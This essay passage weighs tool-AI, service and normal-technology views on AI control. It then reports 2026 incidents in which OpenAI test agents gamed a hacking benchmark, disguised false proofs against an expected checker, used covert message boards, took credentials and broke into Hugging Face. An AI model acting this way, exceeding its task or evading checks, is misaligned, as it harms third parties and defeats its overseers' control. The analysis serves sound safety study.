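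Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the early arrival of strong AGI would defeat their worldview. Proponents of a worldview rarely name such an event, but this one mainly tests the speed of progress. Strong AGI might arrive in 2031 and remain under control, which would refute their timetable without producing an independent optimizer. A system well short of strong AGI might also evade its operators in 2028, and that would not count under the agreed test. The claim about control would be refuted by a system that gained and kept significant power even though its operators had seriously applied monitoring, restricted access and the other methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Someone would have to specify in advance what counts as applying them seriously, because otherwise anyone could explain away every failure as poor practice.

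The joint statement also expected that before strong AGI, AI would mostly work as a tool and would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. Six months later, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticized the announcement because the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. They still thought it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. An agent can work alone for a long time and still accept correction, so this does not show that control is failing. But it does make the forecast less reliable on long autonomous operation, which is one difference between an agent and a tool.

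*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) is more sceptical that such views can be tested. It argues that any position on AI's long-term course must answer three questions: whether people can build a non-biological intelligence and recognize it, what time frame suits a prediction, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. It also argues that none of the available answers can be scientifically proven. The joint statement suggests that this is too pessimistic about the next ten years, because two opposed groups named an event and a deadline. The argument applies better to the more distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what will come after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers.

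### The same advice from opposite forecasts

The joint statement comes from people who disagree sharply about the future. The three from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. All of them still agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. These prescriptions can't depend on either forecast, because both sides accept them.

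Critics have combined the parts in other ways. An essay titled *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, because building defences is more urgent if the technology is dangerous and abnormal. Conversely, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow effects on jobs but thought that AI's risks justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release.

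In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson by separating their forecast about jobs from their argument about misuse. The forecast depends on how slowly organizations adopt AI. Attackers do not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything, so the argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on whether society strengthens its defences.

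Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention extraordinary if it acts against harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the usual democratic process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Here "normal" describes a way of governing that relies mainly on better defences, which they call resilience. This advice could still be right even if a very capable new model appeared, but evidence that defences had failed where a restriction on release would have worked would count against it.

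### What kind of word "organ" is

Stiegler wrote little about whether an AI system might come to resist its operators, so he left no forecast about it to test. His contribution is definitional, and he sometimes acknowledged this. In his first Nanjing lecture, he reasoned that "if we agree to say" that every product of exosomatization is technical, then language is technical too. That conclusion follows from a decision about how to use the word "technical". It is harder to tell whether his use of "organ" is also definitional, since the term could state a fact, set a rule for studying technology or serve as a metaphor.

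As a statement of fact, general organology means that human bodily organs always work in relation to artificial ones, a claim Stiegler called his point of departure. Evidence could count against it, such as the discovery of a human population that had lived for generations without tools, clothing or language. Nobody expects to find one, so the claim is probably safe. But it means only that people depend on artefacts, and an AI system would lack independence only if artefacts also depended on people. Canguilhem came closer to this second claim when he made it a condition that a machine cannot construct itself. A system that obtained its own computers, repaired itself and paid its own bills would be evidence against the second claim but not against Stiegler's.

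If "organ" is read as a rule for study, researchers should examine a technology together with the bodies and institutions around it. Stiegler described general organology as a set of rules for analysing, thinking and prescribing, which fits this reading well. No observation can refute a rule, though experience can show whether it is useful. An investigator who followed this one after an accident would look at staff working hours and company contracts as well as the software. The rule would be worth keeping if such investigations regularly found causes that others had missed, but not if they mostly found that a software fault fully explained the accident.

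The word also has a long history as a metaphor. The Greek *organon* meant both an instrument and an organ of the body, and "organization" comes from the same root. The metaphor lets us ask what dose of a technology is healthy, whether a society can reject one as a body rejects a transplant, and what a person loses when a device fails, as if they had lost a limb. Taken literally, the idea is trivial, since it means only that tools extend human abilities and can do good or harm. Stiegler calls artificial organs "non-organic organs", a phrase that conveys both the likeness and the difference.

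The differences between software and a bodily organ matter most for control. A kidney cannot leave the body and dies when the body does, whereas someone can copy software to another computer in seconds, and the copy can keep running after the company that made it has closed. The similarities don't guarantee control either. A tumour grows from the body's own cells, and doctors can't understand it without studying the body, yet it escapes the controls that regulate other cells. Stiegler recognized that a part can damage the whole it belongs to when he warned about toxic arrangements of organs.

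None of these readings of "organ" shows that an AI system will accept correction. As a statement of fact, the term describes people's dependence on artefacts. As a rule, it guides an investigation. As a metaphor, it has to allow for tumours, which grow from the body but escape its control.

### From definition to reassurance

When people draw reassurance from a definition, they usually change the meaning of "independent". They argue that no AI system is independent because every one depends on people for its electricity, data and purpose, and listeners take this to mean that no AI system will act against the people in charge of it. An embezzling bookkeeper depends on her firm in every relevant way, since she needs its accounts, customers and trust, but she still acts without approval and hides what she is doing.

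Being untestable at present would not make fears of an uncontrollable superintelligence false. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs an argument by the investor Marc Andreessen that uses a definition of science to dismiss them. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and concludes that these fears are not a legitimate scientific concern. The untestable parts of the four views may also be true, but they provide no evidence that AI is safe.

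Narayanan and Kapoor run a related risk when they call superintelligence incoherent, because a reader who remembers only that claim may conclude that there is nothing to control. If the word is too vague to use, the danger still needs to be described in other words, as they did with "capability" and "power".

Defenders of these frames can reply that a frame is useful for more than forecasting. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that "AI" is unclear as a description but still has normative force, because using the word can credit a system with autonomy or authority. It also argues that panic about increasingly independent AI makes that independence seem more real and feeds the hype of the companies selling AI. On this view, calling AI an organ, a tool or a normal technology helps keep attention on the people who build, own and profit from it.

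A company could be responsible for its AI agents whether or not the agents had aims of their own. Many countries have a similar rule for dogs. A dog's keeper must pay if it bites someone, even if it had never bitten anyone before. The rule doesn't depend on a prediction about the dog. Legislators adopted it because dogs sometimes do things their keepers did not intend, and it gives keepers a reason to keep their dogs on a lead.

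This is a good reply, and it removes much of the objection to Stiegler in particular, but it has two limits. First, holding a keeper responsible protects people only if the keeper can restrain the dog, and compensation comes after the bite. For a harm that nobody could repair or pay for, a rule about responsibility has to come with some estimate of what the system might do. Second, a frame can shape what people look for. Investigators who assume that software cannot be independent may record a system's attempts to avoid correction as ordinary negligence by its owner. The owner may well have been negligent, but the engineers also need to know about those attempts.

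The table sets the views against the four claims. Its entries are interpretations, since none of the authors used this scheme.

| | It will not become an independent optimizer | It need not | It should not | "Independent" misdescribes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The default expectation in 2012, though people might still build agents; less firm by 2016 | Yes, though a tool may be less useful than an agent | Yes, with human review removed only step by step | For tools only, which by definition want nothing |
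| Comprehensive AI services | Services expected first; general agents judged likely by 2023 | Yes, the central claim | Yes | No, since services can combine into an agent |
| AI as normal technology | Yes, as the median outcome for the foreseeable future | Yes, because limits outside the system can suffice | Yes, mainly through resilience and ordinary regulation | In part, since it places agency in people and organizations |
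| General organology | No clear forecast | Not argued by comparing benefits | Advice on a different point: redesign AI so that people gain knowledge | Yes, the central claim, though an organ can become toxic |

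## Whether competition and training turn tools and services into agents

Companies might build agents even if everyone agreed that advisers and bounded services were safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, argues that buyers may prefer an agent because it is faster, and that developers may find a system does its job better when it can make more choices for itself. A separate worry is that a system trained only to predict could come to pursue goals without anybody deciding to build an agent.

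### The reviewer as a bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, states that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Gwern applied the law to people who approve a machine's work.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, of which a machine works for 50 and a person spends 10 checking the result. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, its part takes half a minute and the whole task takes 10.5 minutes. That is less than six times faster, and even an infinitely fast machine could not bring the total below 10 minutes. A rival firm that skips the review finishes in half a minute, so a firm that keeps its reviewer takes 21 times as long per task.

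Review therefore takes up a larger share of the total time as the machine improves. Removing the reviewer would have saved a sixth of the time at the start and would now save about 95 per cent. Gwern concluded that a firm may gain by replacing the person even with a system that is worse in many respects, provided it is much cheaper or faster.

A human reviewer can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare the openings. Gwern also mentions aviation, where human error causes most accidents, and doubts whether pilots who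 oversee an autopilot make flights safer overall. The aviation example is weaker, because accident statistics leave out the flights pilots saved.

Gwern thought that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather arrive without driving. He acknowledged that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones, could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would remain.

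The calculation compares reviewing everything with reviewing nothing, but a person can also review a sample. Checking one task in ten takes an average of one minute per task, which brings the total to 1.5 minutes, one-fortieth of the original hour. Competition therefore works strongly against tool AI in Karnofsky's sense, where a person takes every action, and less strongly against supervision in general.

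### Learning by choosing what to learn from

Gwern gave more weight to his second argument, that systems able to choose their own data and computation learn better. Suppose a chemist wants to find, to within a thousandth of a gram, the dose between 0 and 1 gram at which a substance becomes toxic to cells. A system that learns from a fixed set of evenly spaced tests needs about 1,000 of them. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can start at half a gram, discard the half of the range that the result rules out, and repeat. It needs 10 tests, because halving the range ten times divides it by 1,024.

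The same principle applies to messier, real problems. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will learn more from a second cat than from a hundredth dog, so it helps if the program can request more photographs of cats. The advantage is greatest where success is rare. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips an object, so even a large record of its movements may contain nothing worth learning, but a robot that tries its best guess and adjusts can make progress. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

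Fixed data can also have dangerous gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work seldom show what those mistakes lead to. Gwern pointed out that a tool trained on such records may be unsafe because it fails outside routine situations. Drexler gave a similar example, in which a driving system trained only on roads may respond badly to children chasing balls, because they are rare on roads and common on playgrounds. Gwern would let the system explore, while Drexler would connect it to a component that learned about children somewhere else. Drexler's solution is clearly better for a car on a public road, but it requires somebody to foresee what the car will need to know.

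Gwern also uses the word "action" for many choices made entirely inside the computer, such as which words of a sentence to give most weight, how long to keep calculating and how to design a network. Making these choices does not turn a translation program into another kind of program. Drexler cited some of the same experiments, including Zoph and Le's use of reinforcement learning to design neural networks, as evidence that such training often produces systems that are not agents. Gwern and Drexler agree about the experiments but use the word "action" differently.

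The learning argument therefore supports agents in the usual sense only where the necessary data does not yet exist and a simulation can't supply it. AlphaGo's practice games affected nothing outside the computer, but drug trials and economic policy affect people. Karnofsky proposed that a tool could explain what data it would collect there and leave the collecting to others. This is possible, but it brings back the slow human step that the first argument is about.

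### A proof and what it leaves out

Gwern offered what he called a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so its options include all of the tool's. Its best option is therefore at least as good as the tool's, and better where acting helps. Gwern added that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

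The proof is correct about the score, but the score may leave out things that matter. When the chess program could take over other people's computers, its expected utility rose from 0.75 to 0.875, consistent with the proof, but the owners of the computers were worse off.

The proof also leaves out the value of knowing that a system can't do something. A bank may prefer a terminal that cannot transfer money to one that can but normally doesn't, because it has to monitor only the second. An agent that behaves like a tool today produces the same output as a tool, but its buyer must keep checking that it still behaves like one.

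The largest omission is the cost of errors. Return to the fast machine, and suppose that each error takes 500 minutes of work to repair, while a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors before they do any harm. The average cost of a task, in minutes, then depends on how often the machine is wrong:

| Error rate | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 15.5 | 25.5 |
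| 2.5% | 13 | 13 |
| 1% | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Review saves more time than it takes as long as the machine errs more than once in 40 tasks. If an error wastes 50,000 minutes, review is worthwhile until the machine errs less than once in 4,000 tasks. Better machines make review less worthwhile, as Gwern argued, but the error rate at which a firm should drop it varies widely between kinds of work.

Liability also affects whether a firm keeps human review. Suppose four-fifths of the damage falls on strangers whom the firm does not have to compensate. The firm then counts only 100 of the 500 minutes, and it saves money by dropping review at any error rate below 12.5 per cent. A law that makes it pay for all the damage moves the threshold back to 2.5 per cent. How far competition removes people from the process therefore depends partly on courts and legislatures.

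### Goals that training might produce

In both of Gwern's arguments, somebody chooses to build or buy an agent. Another claim is that training can produce goal-seeking in a system that its developers built only to make predictions.

Training adjusts a system's internal numbers in whatever way reduces its errors. Working out which moves are good helps a system predict a strong chess player's next move, so training may produce something like a chess planner inside the predictor. AI safety researchers use the term mesa-optimizer for a learned component that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, which may differ from the training objective. Gwern suggested that a planner inside a tool might discover the dangerous intermediate goals of instrumental convergence. He considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could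 imitate agents after learning only to predict text. People write with aims in mind, so a good predictor of their writing must predict what someone with an aim will do next.

Imitating an agent is different from having a goal. A model asked to continue a story about a thief describes what a thief would do, and the imitation stops when the story ends. It becomes dangerous if other software carries out the actions it describes, because it then has real effects for as long as it lasts. A system with its own goal would keep pursuing it in unrelated tasks whose instructions gave it no reason to. GPT-3's role-playing is good evidence that prediction can teach a system to imitate agents, but it is not evidence of a lasting goal.

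Participants in a 2023 forum thread, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, disagreed about how worrying this is. One thought ChatGPT already showed enough common sense to make a 2017 account by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares look mistaken. Soares had described how hard it would be to get a machine to fill a cauldron without flooding the room or resisting its off switch. Another participant explained that ChatGPT had learned from human language that such a request means filling the cauldron, not making as certain as possible that it is full. A third replied that a neutral predictor might pick up agency and deception from its training data, citing a short story by Gwern, which illustrates the possibility without testing it. ChatGPT's success is a good answer to the fear that machines will take instructions too literally, but it does little to address the fear of a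 system that understands the instruction and pursues something else.

Developers now usually follow training on prediction with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Drexler argued that it is a mistake to infer from the word "reward" that the system wants it. A reward is a signal that the training program uses to adjust the system. When researchers trained one system on several Atari games, they had to keep rescaling the scores so that it learned something useful from each game, which would be strange if the scores measured what the system valued. Many copies of a system also pool their experience, and a copy may make moves that lower its own score because the others learn from them.

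Drexler's distinction shows that a system trained with rewards need not seek rewards, but training may still give it another aim or habit that its developers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They consider long training on a single objective notorious for such results, and they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. That expectation is reasonable when the failure is as obvious as the boat's, but less reassuring when a system does its job well most of the time and has learned an unwanted way of doing part of it.

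Drexler had an emergency plan for developers whose most capable systems became too opaque to trust. They would go back to an earlier, harmless version and repeat development from there as a contest to produce the shortest program that could learn a wide range of tasks, from translation to spacecraft design. Every stored fact would lengthen the program, so the contest would remove geography, history and anything else a plan against people might depend on. Developers would then train the winner separately for each job. The makers of language models have instead gone in the opposite direction, because much of what their customers pay for is broad knowledge of the world.

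### Competitive pressure in the four views

Karnofsky said the least about competition. He trusted reasonable developers to be careful and treated reckless ones as a security problem. His separability argument implies that a programmer can always have the software display a result instead of acting on it. Gwern calculates what a developer loses by only displaying the result, and a firm with competitors may be unwilling to accept that loss.

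Drexler accepted that disadvantage for fast, repeated decisions but denied that it applies to strategy. Simple arithmetic supports him, because the time spent on review depends on how often it happens. Ten minutes on each of 48 tasks fills an eight-hour day, whereas a board that spends two days a year choosing a strategy uses about half of one per cent of the year. Slow deliberation is also compatible with a fast response. For example, American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, and the strategy provides for immediate retaliation. Drexler reasoned that handing higher-level decisions to AI brings growing risks and shrinking benefits, so senior leaders would keep their authority unless more powerful people removed them.

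This is convincing for decisions that somebody recognizes as strategic. But if a company's agents set its prices, choose its suppliers and answer its customers, their thousands of small choices may settle much of its strategy before the board discusses it. Drexler also warned that competition could favour advisers that produce "perversely appealing messages", so an adviser can become harmful without becoming an agent.

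Drexler did not think that leaders could prevent dangerous agents merely by keeping strategic decisions for themselves. In a later post, quoted in the forum discussion *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that such agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". He planned to have defences ready first, including security systems with far greater resources than any hostile agent. This plan fails if competition produces the agents before those defences are ready.

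In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede Gwern's central point about approval. They write that where human review is more than a formality, a less safe competitor may win. They still expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be good business. The table above shows that either can happen, depending on the error rate. At 5 per cent, the firm that reviews its machine's work has lower costs than one that doesn't, but at 1 per cent it has higher costs. Their argument therefore holds well for unreliable machines but is less reassuring about machines whose failures are rare and severe.

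They propose regulation for such cases. Companies have often raced to cut safety, and their examples include American steamboats in the nineteenth century and meatpacking and clothing factories in the early twentieth. Companies in these industries could pass the cost of accidents to workers and customers, and the races ended once regulators made the companies bear it. High-speed trading, Gwern's main example of a business that cannot wait for people, also fits their account. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, without requiring anyone to approve each trade.

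Armed forces are a harder case. Gwern noted that the US Air Force struggled to recruit enough people to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was leading these overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover military use, where losing a race may have the worst consequences.

Like Gwern, Stiegler thought that economic selection shapes technology. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he wrote that artificial organs evolve through artificial selection, driven by economics and not biology. But he thought that human knowledge supplies the criteria of selection, and that no biological law dictates how people arrange their organs. So he saw full automation as an economic choice that people can reverse. In a lecture at Durham University in January 2015, he said that societies could continue towards "a generalized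 form of automatic piloting", or they could use automatic systems to support people's ability to break with routine, which he called dis-automatization.

His reason for expecting a crisis was also economic. Industrial societies had shared the gains from higher productivity mainly through wages. If machines replace wage earners, fewer people can buy what the machines make, and the system cannot cover its costs. In *Escaping the anthropocene*, Stiegler (2017) called for economics to be reorganized in response. His main proposal was a contributory income, which would pay people to develop their abilities if they also contributed to projects of value to society. He modeled it on a French scheme dating from 1936 that supports performing artists and film workers between engagements, when many of them rehearse and learn.

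In the 60-minute task, such an income could pay the reviewer to maintain the skills she needs to catch the machine's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's supervisors need those skills too. But the income would not remove the advantage of a rival who uses no reviewer. *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, argues more broadly that Stiegler treated technical innovation as the main driver of history, neglected the profit motive, and relied on economically unjustifiable predictions about automation. If firms automate for profit, a society that wants to reverse the process has to change what is profitable. The steamboat and meatpacking laws suggest that governments can do this within one industry, but give much less reason to think they can do it across a whole economy with foreign competitors.

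### The record since 2023

When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, it worked much like a tool. It answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. One participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing this early, but thought Gwern was winning because companies were turning their text generators into agents as fast as they could.

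METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to several hours for the leading models of late 2025.

These figures support the premise of Gwern's economic argument, that machines can do more and more of a job between human checks. Suppose a person checks a 16-hour project at intervals equal to the longest task the machine can complete on its own half the time. The project would need 240 checks if that task were four minutes long, but only four if it were four hours long. The person's part in the work can therefore shrink greatly without anyone deciding to abolish review.

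The same figures also support Narayanan and Kapoor. A model that fails half the time has an error rate far above the 2.5 per cent at which review stopped paying for itself in the example, so a firm that let it work unchecked on tasks of that length would usually lose money. The measure also stops being informative once models can complete most of the longest tasks in the test. Its hours refer to human working time, not how long a model runs. They do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models and more data, so they are weak evidence for the learning argument. Success at a long task set by people does not show whether a system has goals of its own.

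Adoption is harder to judge, because the Census figures on firms' use of AI do not separate advisers from agents or show how closely people supervise them. Gwern gives an older example of a business replacing a tool with something closer to an agent. YouTube switched from simply predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using a system trained by reinforcement learning.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described a gap between what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it, and called it a major barrier to useful agents. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are far less serious than mistakes in driving, but still serious enough to make it hard for an agent to learn on the job. This limits Gwern's learning argument, since an agent gains little from being able to explore if its mistakes are too harmful to tolerate.

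Many current coding agents combine the two designs. They ask the user to approve each command but offer a setting that turns approval off, so the customer decides the trade-off in Gwern's calculation. The setting supports Gwern's economic argument, and the fact that products still include the approval step supports Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Self-driving cars also offer some evidence that a company can lose its market through poor control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. This supports their claim that poor control is bad for business, but the penalty depended on officials who had the power to withdraw the licence. Most office software needs no licence of this kind, so the supplier of a poorly controlled agent has less to lose.

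## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about the four views

When a company lets agents run commands without approving each one, it relies on the limits it has put around them. In July 2026 OpenAI ran agents this way in an internal test of how well its models could attack software. The limits failed, and hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### The break-in

The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one named weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. It meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation,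 spent six days at OpenAI's offices to write it. They found that about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5 per cent on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym estimates that the named weakness offers no way into 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they shared an internal software store with other agents. On 8 July one of them left a request for help there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

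The agents soon worked out how to calculate the proof for any task without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected that a model would also read the record of their work and reject any proof obtained the wrong way. The group then spent most of its effort making a false answer look legitimate. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by handing in the calculated proof.

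The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents found login credentials on 10 July and got into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. METR used AI systems to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, with several motives allowed for each:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or reaching it | 97 |
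| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or computers that others could also use | 66 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Roughly 60 of the 100 were labeled with learning about the scorer as the main motive. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, so their finding that the agents mainly wanted to know how OpenAI was scoring them is plausible but provisional.

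Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the rest the following day. It did not yet know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

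Similar behaviour had begun earlier. OpenAI told a security conference that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. In September Fortune (2026) reported that agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki for private messages. Two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. In August the UK AI Security Institute published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber testing. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

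OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions for METR's investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the text. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for these terms, and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

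### The marks of independence

The July agents ran commands without a person approving each one, as OpenAI had intended. They also left their tasks without approval, which OpenAI had not intended, and they often recognized that they were doing so. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized it to attack only the target server.

The agents also gained resources that nobody had granted them, including open internet access, other people's credentials, a computing environment that another company's customer was renting, and administrator rights over OpenAI's internal software store. They lost access to Hugging Face within days, but OpenAI has said the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

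It is harder to tell whether the agents pursued an aim that their operators did not intend. People told them to pass the test and how to pass it, and the agents kept the aim but ignored the instructions on method. They could be described as pursuing what OpenAI had asked for by forbidden means, or as pursuing a passing score when OpenAI wanted to measure a skill. The UN panel's rough test is that competence corrects mistakes but makes the pursuit of a wrong goal more effective. By that test, the break-in depended on a mistake, because agents that understood the scoring better could have handed in the calculated proof and would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. The cheating behind the break-in looks like an unintended aim, because those agents would also have cheated more successfully.

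The case does not show one of the marks, resistance to correction. The agents worked around automated security checks from both companies, but METR describes no instance of an agent carrying on after a person told it to stop. When credentials stopped working, some of the remaining agents waited, and one told the others that this line of work was dead. The agents had plenty to hide, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to a malicious submission.

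Individual agents also did not protect themselves as Omohundro's chess robot would. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One that thought it could no longer pass wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Omohundro had allowed for this kind of exception in a system close to ruin. The agents also passed on their work. The one that left the first request for help gave its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Ending a single run would therefore not have stopped the project. Whether the group would have resisted an attempt to stop all of them is unknown, since the process that ended so many on 12 July seems to have given no warning.

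### Alignment, security or a normal accident

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives two explanations. The models were working under reduced safeguards, and they took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In a later statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that misalignment had affected security in this case.

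Many AI safety researchers stress the misalignment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that these researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and such incidents to become more frequent and more damaging. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The strongest evidence for this reading is that the agents' own objections had little effect. Some asked in their reasoning whether the attack was ethical, and at least one declined to join. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person,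 and none that did.

Cybersecurity practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, and do not regard the attack as a milestone in hacking. The sequence of events gives them a good case. An agent gained administrator access to the internal software store on 26 June. On 4 July agents caused an outage there, which prompted a security investigation. OpenAI installed a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the old message board, and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built another board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also concludes that guardrails already in use in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

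The two explanations are compatible, since the agents would not have reached Hugging Face if they had been properly isolated, or if they had respected the limits of their task and not exploited the gaps. The disagreement is about which failure is more useful to work on. OpenAI plans to work on both, by improving network protection and monitoring and by changing how it trains and audits its models.

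The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a different interpretation. Its title uses a term from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some technological systems are so complex that even flawless management can't prevent unexpected failures. The think tank compares the incidents of July 2026 with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell student wrote to measure the early internet and that disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, although an international network of such teams took some 15 years to build. In the think tank's view, a small accident whose causes people can reconstruct is valuable, and governments should use it to prepare for deliberate attacks.

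The comparison is useful for thinking about institutions. It works less well as an explanation, because OpenAI's management was far from flawless and had received a warning in the week before the attack. Perrow also drew a different lesson, that society might have to redesign or abandon such systems. The think tank replies that people may decide this would be worse than having occasional accidents. That reply is easier to accept for a break-in with limited damage than for an accident nobody could repair. "Normal" here also means only that accidents will happen, which is a weaker claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's that people can keep AI under control.

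### The dispute over "rogue"

Reporters quickly called the agents rogue, as Forlini (2026) did for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Nate Soares went further and called the break-in "GPT's first felony", which treats the model as the offender.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) rejects the word "rogue". Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a general intelligence that cannot see when carrying out a command has become absurd. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, and by doing so they become responsible for it. Archer regards this ability as part of general intelligence. He calls language models "plot extenders" because they continue a story from within, and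 he thinks giving them tools or a body does not change that. He therefore sees their apparent rebellion as a sign that their generality has reached its limit.

This describes the July agents rather well, since they treated an impossible task as one more obstacle. But a system that never questions its plan, like Simondon's machine with fixed goals, gives little reassurance that people can control it. There is also no contradiction if general intelligence means only skill at finding means to ends, as it did for Bostrom. Archer himself holds that these systems pose real risks.

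Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "rogue". A rogue trader breaks his bank's limits, often to make the profits the bank judges him by, while a rogue elephant has left its herd and lives alone. The evidence supports the comparison with the trader, since the agents broke the rules to do well on their employer's measure. It doesn't show that they had abandoned that measure for purposes of their own. Hugging Face could not have told from its logs which kind of rogue it was dealing with. Its first announcement described an "attacker" and an "adversary" and did not say who had set the agents to work.

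In the trader comparison, the bank also remains responsible, so calling the agents rogue in this sense need not let OpenAI escape liability. Tucker and colleagues feared that talk of misaligned machines would let it do so.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay on the incidents on 14 September 2026, in which they sought a middle position between the safety and security communities. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the summer's incidents are mainly about security. But they do not agree that the problem is solved. They think 30-year-old methods will not be enough for increasingly capable agents, and that companies will be able to control such agents only if they invest in doing so. They propose research into better control, work to turn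 known techniques into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that people use those tools.

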